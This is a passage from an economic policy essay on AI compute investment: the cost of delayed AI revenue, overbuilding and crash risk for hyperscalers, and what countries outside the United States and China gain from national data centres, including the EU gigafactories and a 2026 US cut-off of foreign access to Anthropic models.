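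| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The top row comes closest to a world where the threshold is late. In that row, nobody has misjudged the first jump and AI has added 5 per cent to the economy, but yearly investment still falls by about 60 per cent from its 2027 level because the companies have built what they need and only have to replace it. A country that counts on private companies to keep expanding until the threshold could be disappointed even without a crash. If American companies cut their chip purchases by that much and Chinese companies didn't, a spending ratio of four to one would drop to 1.6 to one.

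All this describes what managers seem to believe, and Wachter and Wachter are clear that managers may be wrong. Their figures for individual companies only partly match Cahn's two groups. Oracle's investment makes sense only if productivity rises sixfold, which fits his suspicion. But Meta needs a rise of 2.5 times and Microsoft 3.6 times, so on this measure Microsoft is making a bolder bet than Meta.

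### What does it cost to get the date wrong?

Dario Amodei limits Anthropic's compute purchases partly because he is unsure when extremely capable AI will arrive, and he is even less sure when it will start to make money (Fortune, 2026). In a February interview, he told Dwarkesh Patel that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after the technology, or conceivably five. A drug discovered by AI, for instance, still needs clinical trials and factories to produce it.

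A delay hurts most when a company has planned for fast growth. If the company planned for revenue to grow g-fold a year and everything happens d years late, it receives g^(−d) of that planned revenue.

| Planned growth | Six months late | One year late | Two years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year | 82% | 67% | 44% |
| 3 times a year | 58% | 33% | 11% |
| 10 times a year | 32% | 10% | 1% |

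If Anthropic had bought compute on the assumption that its revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, a six-month delay in that growth would have left it with a third of the expected revenue to pay the same compute bill.

Amodei gave Patel a simplified example of how this affects research. A company buys $100 billion of compute and uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research. Its profit is $50 billion. If customers turn out to want only half as much, revenue is $75 billion and the company loses $25 billion, but it has $75 billion of compute left for research instead of $50 billion. Weak demand therefore leaves a laboratory with more of the research compute that early investors want it to have, as long as somebody covers its losses.

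Anthropic's commitments reflect this caution, at least in the short run. It has promised to spend $900.9 billion, almost all on compute. About $71 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, less than its current annualized revenue. From then until the end of 2030 it owes an average of about $117 billion a year, so revenue has to rise roughly 45 per cent above its current level just to pay for compute. OpenAI looks more exposed. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh puts its compute commitments at $750 billion, about 15 times its annualized revenue, compared with 11 times for Anthropic.

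### Do private companies spend too much or too little?

Private companies may spend less than is good for the nation, because they usually earn nothing from making their country safer and capture only part of the value of their inventions. Cautious managers may reduce spending further.

In a race where the winner takes most of the market, however, each company invests as though it might win, and together they invest more than the market can repay. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which one company controls all of AI and knows that the technology will be as important as the internet. That company would still build slowly, learning from each data centre before starting the next. Real companies hurry because a rival might take the land, power and workers first. Overbuilding can be a rational defence for the richest companies, since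 only they can survive the losses.

In 2026 competition seems to affect companies' spending more than fear does. Companies that are already spending nearly all their cash don't seem to be held back by fear, so the case for subsidising their chip purchases is weak. It would be stronger after a crash, when private companies might stop buying just as the threshold came closer.

The Wachters' model gives a rough estimate of the effect of public support. If a government guarantee cut the return that investors require from 15 to 10 per cent, each dollar of capital would have to earn 35 cents a year instead of 40, and companies would want about 22 per cent more capital. A subsidy worth 10 per cent of the cost would increase the capital they want by about 17 per cent. These effects are modest because most of the yearly cost comes from chips ageing, which cheaper loans don't slow. While chip factories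 are at full capacity, some of the money would only raise prices.

A guarantee also encourages bad projects, since taxpayers share the losses. The government could instead pay data-centre owners for the right to take over their chips in an emergency. This would pay for emergency readiness, which companies otherwise have no reason to provide, while leaving them with the risk that ordinary demand is lower than expected.

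### What could stop the building?

The most obvious danger is debt. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In one circular arrangement, Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, which rents Amazon's chips. The Wachters based their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on orders from Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic's revenue fell short, Amazon could lose a customer and much of the value of its stake at the same time.

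The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. Because this includes leases, guarantees and purchase commitments as well as debt (EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026)), much of it isn't due yet. Some of it is off the companies' balance sheets, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell who would bear a loss.

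Investors are already nervous. Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November, though prices partly recovered. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8 per cent on 4 December, when news came out that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, just after senators had questioned Nvidia's chief executive. According to Global Times, the investor Steve Eisman warned that if OpenAI or Anthropic couldn't meet its commitments, the damage could spread through the whole supply chain. So far the Bank has seen only limited effects on other markets.

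The economist Servaas Storm thinks the boom will end whatever lenders do. In April, Storm (2026) argued in *Russell's Teapot* that the bubble had peaked, citing cash shortages at AI companies, a price war, trouble in private lending and rising energy costs, and predicted that AI's effect on productivity would disappoint. OpenAI and Anthropic have since cut some prices, consistent with a price war, but Anthropic's annualized revenue has also grown from $30 billion to $81 billion, which is hard to reconcile with a peak that spring.

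Governments may be less able to rescue the industry than they were to rescue the banks in 2008. Public debt is rising in most countries, interest rates are high, and the Bank thinks AI borrowing may be pushing rates up.

Local resistance is more likely to slow data centre construction than to end it. The Richmond Fed notes that data centres strain electricity and water supplies where they cluster. Residents have an understandable reason to object, and some power to do so, since builders need local permits. But developers can go elsewhere. Reuters' *How Big Tech’s $630b AI splurge will fall short* describes them moving to remote parts of Texas, where permits are easier to get but skilled workers are scarce. Opposition would limit compute nationally only if it spread to most of the places with spare power.

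Nearly 60 per cent of data-centre projects ran more than three months late in 2025, and a project budgeted at $1 billion can easily end up costing $1.3 billion. About a third of the American sites under construction plan to generate their own electricity, but manufacturers have sold out of almost all suitable gas turbines until 2029. Reuters compares this to the oil industry, which nearly tripled its yearly investment between 2000 and 2013 while production barely rose.

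A construction delay is especially expensive when the chips arrive on time. If $10 billion of chips sit idle for a year because a transformer is late, they lose about $2.5 billion in value at the Wachters' depreciation rate. But delays also limit how much companies can overbuild. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

### What would be left after a crash?

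A crash would ruin some of the owners, but the data centres would still be there. Alphabet says about 65 per cent of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The other 35 per cent went on data centres, parts of which can last up to 40 years. If the other three companies divide their money the same way, about $255 billion of 2026 spending is going into data centres that could outlast several generations of chips. The telecommunications companies that laid too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s lost heavily, but later internet companies used the cable.

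The most likely buyers are technology companies with large businesses outside AI, though several of them would also be short of cash. Lenders would take over some sites and rent them out cheaply. Surviving laboratories could then afford more experiments, so a collapse in AI revenue might speed up research for a while. The American government could buy or rent capacity for much less than the cost of building it.

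Chinese companies might want the compute too, since they can still use American data centres from abroad, and a desperate owner would have good reason to rent to them. A crash could therefore shift American compute to Chinese laboratories without any chips leaving the country, unless Washington blocked this remote access first.

After a crash, national capability would suffer mainly because companies stopped ordering chips. If American companies bought none for two years, their existing stock would lose about 44 per cent of its value at the Wachters' rate. That would shrink a sevenfold lead to about fourfold, which the United States would keep unless China's stock roughly quadrupled in the meantime. But chipmakers would also have cut investment, and restarting their expansion would take years. If the threshold arrived soon after the crash, the country that had spent most would have ageing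 chips bought at boom prices, while its rivals could have bought newer ones for less.

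## What can countries outside the United States and China gain by building data centres?

Countries outside the United States and China together hold 10 to 18 per cent of the world's AI compute. None of them is likely to automate AI research first, so the usual reason for buying chips early doesn't apply. They may still want data centres to keep AI running if a foreign supplier cuts them off, to keep sensitive work at home, or to earn money.

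### What is the compute for?

Governments often buy chips before deciding how to use them, as the policy analyst Anton Leicht argued in *Datacenter Delusions* (2025). He described four levels of capability a country could aim for.

| Level | Purpose | Chips and sites | What else the country needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised inference | Run systems that handle secrets, control vital services or must respond very fast | Sites near the users, with strong protection against spies and saboteurs | A forecast of which services will need it |
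| All domestic inference | Stop depending on imported AI services | Older chips or chips made for inference, with tight security if they run closed models | Customers who will pay more, or whom the law obliges to, and steady imports of chips and models |
| Training specialised models | Keep control of military models, or train on confidential data | A small number of the best chips | Valuable data that others don't have |
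| Training frontier models | Match the leading laboratories | As many of the best chips as possible | Top researchers, and a reason to expect success where most challengers have failed |

Leicht doubts that the second level is worth the cost for many countries. Nobody can store AI output the way they store oil or gas, so a cut-off hurts immediately. But a country that runs all its AI at home still depends on imports for new chips and models.

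Leicht thought most national projects aimed at none of the four levels. They typically planned for 100,000 to 500,000 H100 equivalents within two years, with few provisions for security and no estimate of demand. The owners would have to rent out spare capacity in small batches, competing with American cloud companies and Gulf states that have lower costs. He expected this to be a poor business.

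Such projects have so far done better in the chip shortage than Leicht expected. Chip rents were so high in 2026 that a country could probably have found customers even if it had bought chips without a plan. That may change if the shortage eases in 2027 or later, when many of the planned data centres open. Leicht may also overstate how hard it is to move between levels, since good chips can train a small model one month and serve customers the next, although security is much harder to add to a finished building.

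### Selling compute to everyone else

A country can also build more data centre capacity than it needs and sell the rest, as oil producers do. Leicht thinks this would bring in rent and some influence over world prices. It would also give the exporter something to offer large economies that discover too late that they are short of AI. In a serious conflict between the United States and China, the exporter could threaten to switch sides and take its chips with it.

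A major oil power in the 2010s controlled about 5 per cent of world production. Leicht's best case for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was about 2 million H100 equivalents through 2026 and up to 20 million in the 2030s, perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the world's supply. He saw almost no other country on course for such a share. The UAE's main advantage is that it can get chips running quickly, with plenty of energy and little political opposition.

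War has since made this plan riskier. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Iran's military has also threatened the UAE data centre planned for OpenAI. By one estimate, insurers raised the price of war cover in the Gulf nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured.

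Electricity also limits the Gulf, though less so for a single project. The UAE's planned five-gigawatt campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year at full power, or 5 to 6 per cent of what the Gulf countries together generated in 2023. But Epoch AI expects AI data centres worldwide to draw more than 100 gigawatts by 2030, which over a year would be more than all the electricity the Gulf countries generated in 2023.

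### The June 2026 cut-off

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, even a foreigner working legally in the United States. Reports suggest somebody had found a way around the models' safeguards and exposed their hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos, and foreign users got Fable back on 1 July.

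Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, examine what this means for countries without a frontier laboratory. Lawyers they cite consider it the first time a government has enforced export controls against access to a running model. Allies got no exemption at first, and the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight.

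Owning a data centre would not have helped by itself. Customers who reached the models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, not on the owners of the chips. A country can keep using AI through such a cut-off only if it has its own chips and a model that nobody can withdraw.

Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can afford enough domestic inference for government and essential services, which they estimate would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million. Testing models independently and training people to run them costs tens of millions a year. Control over data depends mostly on law.

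*Compute Scarcity and National AI Capability* considers frontier training out of reach for countries other than the United States and China. It takes billions of dollars, and more each year, as well as gigawatts of power and more researchers than a small country can hire. Because algorithms improve, a determined state can always afford to build something like last year's best model, but its adversaries may have this year's by then.

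The fallback is cheap enough to keep ready. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. One installation of that size would cost about $1.1 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, or about $6 million at $10.50, the rental price of the newest chips in May 2026. A government would need many installations to serve a whole country, so the estimates run to hundreds of millions of dollars.

But the strongest open models are Chinese, and Beijing could stop releasing them. In July, Washington was also reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to store the weights themselves instead of relying on a hosted service. A stored model can't be switched off, but it falls further behind each month, and replacing it depends on somebody releasing a better one.

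They also recommend that governments negotiate guaranteed access, with published criteria for any restriction, advance notice and exemptions for allies. The history of satellite navigation suggests that such promises have limits, even between allies. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

### Why speed matters more than cheap power

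Some governments do want large data centres, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled what attracts the companies that build them. They estimated what the same 100-megawatt AI data centre would be worth in ten countries, based on its earnings over 12 years, the cost of building and running it, and its value at the end. They discounted future money by about 6 per cent a year. In the United States, they estimated that the data centre would be worth roughly $10 billion.

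| Change to an American data centre | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | About $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax breaks | $338 million |
| A 20 per cent tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60 per cent of it | $172 million |
| Less generous federal rules on writing off equipment | $61 million |

Electricity costs matter less than many governments assume, because they come to less than 5 per cent of revenue in the model. Cheap land and labour don't save much either, because chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 per cent of the construction budget and cost much the same everywhere.

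The cost of delay is mostly interest. At a discount rate of 6 per cent a year, delaying every payment from a $10 billion project by a year reduces its value to 10 ÷ 1.06, or about $9.43 billion. The loss of $570 million is close to the model's figure. The model assumes that a late data centre will earn as much as an early one once it opens. If prices are highest during a shortage, delay costs more, and a country that needs the compute before a threshold could lose far more than any investor.

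A typical project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE and 24 in the United States, but 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. By this estimate, an 18-month delay in Germany would cost roughly $800 million. Industrial electricity also costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States, which would cost the project about another $441 million. That is a smaller handicap than the delay, but still too large for the German government to ignore.

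The UAE ranks first and the United States second, although the estimates leave out the Iran war. If the war delayed projects by a year and raised building and insurance costs, the UAE would fall to sixth. India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster. The differences between countries are small compared with the effect of demand. The UAE's advantage over the United States is about 3.5 per cent of a project's value, while 5 per cent more revenue would add 8.5 per cent in any country.

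India has offered foreign operators a 20-year tax holiday, which could be worth more than half a billion dollars to a 100-megawatt site. Opening a year sooner could be worth about as much, and faster permits would cost the treasury far less. Tax revenue is one of the main things a country gets from hosting somebody else's data centre, so India is giving away much of the benefit.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also argue that democracies should pool their strengths in a loose network. Canada has hydroelectric power, Australia has sun and minerals, northern Europe has a cool climate, and South Korea and Japan have advanced factories. The United States, its major allies and India together generate much more electricity than China. The partners could approve one another's investments quickly and secure scarce minerals together.

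This plan would certainly help the United States, which is running into local opposition and power shortages at home. The benefit to the other members is less certain. The paper came out on 8 June, and four days later Washington cut off their access to Anthropic's best models. If the coalition hosts American chips without a firm promise of access, its members would share the burden of building data centres, but Washington would still decide who can use the models.

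### What have governments built?

National plans are much larger than what is running.

| Country or bloc | Planned | Running in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Up to seven AI "gigafactories" with at least 600,000 H100 equivalents in all | No gigafactories, but several public supercomputers |
| United Kingdom | A twentyfold increase in public compute by 2030 | About 21 exaFLOPS of public AI capacity, up from 2 |
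| South Korea | A possible three-gigawatt data centre | No major known AI cluster as of June |
| India | Tax breaks and ready-made sites for foreign operators | Government-backed Sarvam language models, in use in health and education |
| United Arab Emirates | A five-gigawatt campus with American partners | A small share of world compute |
| Saudi Arabia | 2,200 megawatts through the state company HUMAIN | A small share of world compute |

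The EU opened bidding for its AI gigafactories in July 2026. It wants four medium-sized sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The headline investment is €30 billion, but only about €1 billion of EU money is firm. Member states have to match that amount, companies pay for most of the rest, and the money for expansion depends on a budget that governments have not yet agreed on.

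The sites will start much smaller. *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), from the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, gives preliminary plans for a first phase of 25,000 H100 equivalents at each medium site and 40,000 at each large one, or 220,000 altogether. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 newer chips by December 2025, each more than twice as powerful as an H100. That single site already had about as much compute as is planned for the first phase of all seven gigafactories combined.

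*EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission hoped to have the gigafactories running by mid-2028. Bidding for the large sites closed on 3 December. *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) gives the deadline for the medium sites as 4 February 2027, 12 weeks later than planned, so that member states can finish their budget procedures. In the Carnegie model, a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $178 million. The EU is offering each medium site €100 million in the first phase, although these sites will start below 100 megawatts.

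The world had about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's figures for China. If that total only doubles each year, the first phase of the gigafactories will add about 0.2 per cent to it in mid-2028. In about two months, a full medium site could still do 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took. But Anthropic spent about $6 billion on compute for research and training in half a year, more than the minimum of €4–5 billion that the Commission expects a gigafactory to cost. European laboratories could soon have enough compute for the final training run of such a model, but not enough to work out how to train it.

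The EU also hasn't chosen among Leicht's levels. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) promises frontier training, fine-tuning and inference from the same sites, for researchers, companies and public bodies. Operators will have to find most of their own customers. These can include the large American cloud companies, which may run their services outside the programme's sovereignty conditions. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that Europe could end up supporting the companies it wants to depend on less. A site with American tenants would still be on European soil and under European law, but the June cut-off showed how little that protects a user who depends on an American model.

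For now, Europe relies on public supercomputers such as JUPITER in Germany, which is one of the world's ten most powerful according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). These supercomputers are valuable for science but small compared with commercial AI data centres.

Britain's position is similar on a smaller scale. Its main public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, enough for roughly 5,000 chips. At the speeds assumed earlier, they would take about two and a half years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. If the world's compute doubles every year between 2025 and 2030, it will grow 32-fold, so Britain's public share could shrink even if it meets its target of a twentyfold increase. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the government isn't trying to match the frontier. It is buying domestic inference,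 national models and the ability to test other people's models, which is close to what Woodward and Rogoyski recommend.

### Is early investment worth it for these countries?

The break-even rule used earlier for the United States also applies to these countries, but the loss they can prevent is different. If a country with 1 per cent of the world's compute buys another 1 per cent, the purchase can only limit the harm if suppliers cut the country off or keep their compute for themselves. It won't prevent another country from reaching the threshold first.

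Suppose a long cut-off would cost a country $30 billion, and domestic inference running open models would prevent all of that loss. If the capacity costs $300 million a year, it is worth having when the chance of a cut-off is above 1 per cent a year. A frontier programme costing $12 billion a year, about what Anthropic has recently spent on research and training compute, would be worth it on the same grounds only if the chance were above 40 per cent, and it would probably fail to reach the frontier anyway. These numbers are illustrative, but the two thresholds are so far apart that quite different assumptions would lead to the same advice.

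A modest version of the case for early investment therefore holds. If AI suddenly becomes much more useful, American companies and agencies will want every chip they can get, and foreign customers without firm contracts may be the first to lose access. Because new capacity takes a long time to build, countries need it beforehand, but only enough for essential services and whatever other work customers will pay for.

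Beyond that, a country would probably gain more by spending the next billion on putting AI to use, particularly if Ding is right that wide adoption matters more than invention. Sharing capacity with neighbours lowers the cost for small countries, but the gigafactory delay shows that waiting for every partner's budget can hold up a project.

Some countries can also bargain for access with things the United States needs. The Netherlands has the only maker of EUV machines, and South Korea has the two largest makers of high-bandwidth memory. South Korea could ask for guaranteed access to American models in return for secure supplies of memory, so its lack of a big AI cluster may matter less than it seems. Threatening to withhold memory would be riskier, because South Korea's manufacturers earn a great deal from American customers and Washington could retaliate.

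Countries such as Finland and Canada, with cheap power and fairly quick approvals, have less need to predict when the threshold will come. They can let foreign companies pay for the data centres, tax the profits, and reserve part of the capacity for national use in an emergency. If the boom ends, the foreign owners will take most of the loss.
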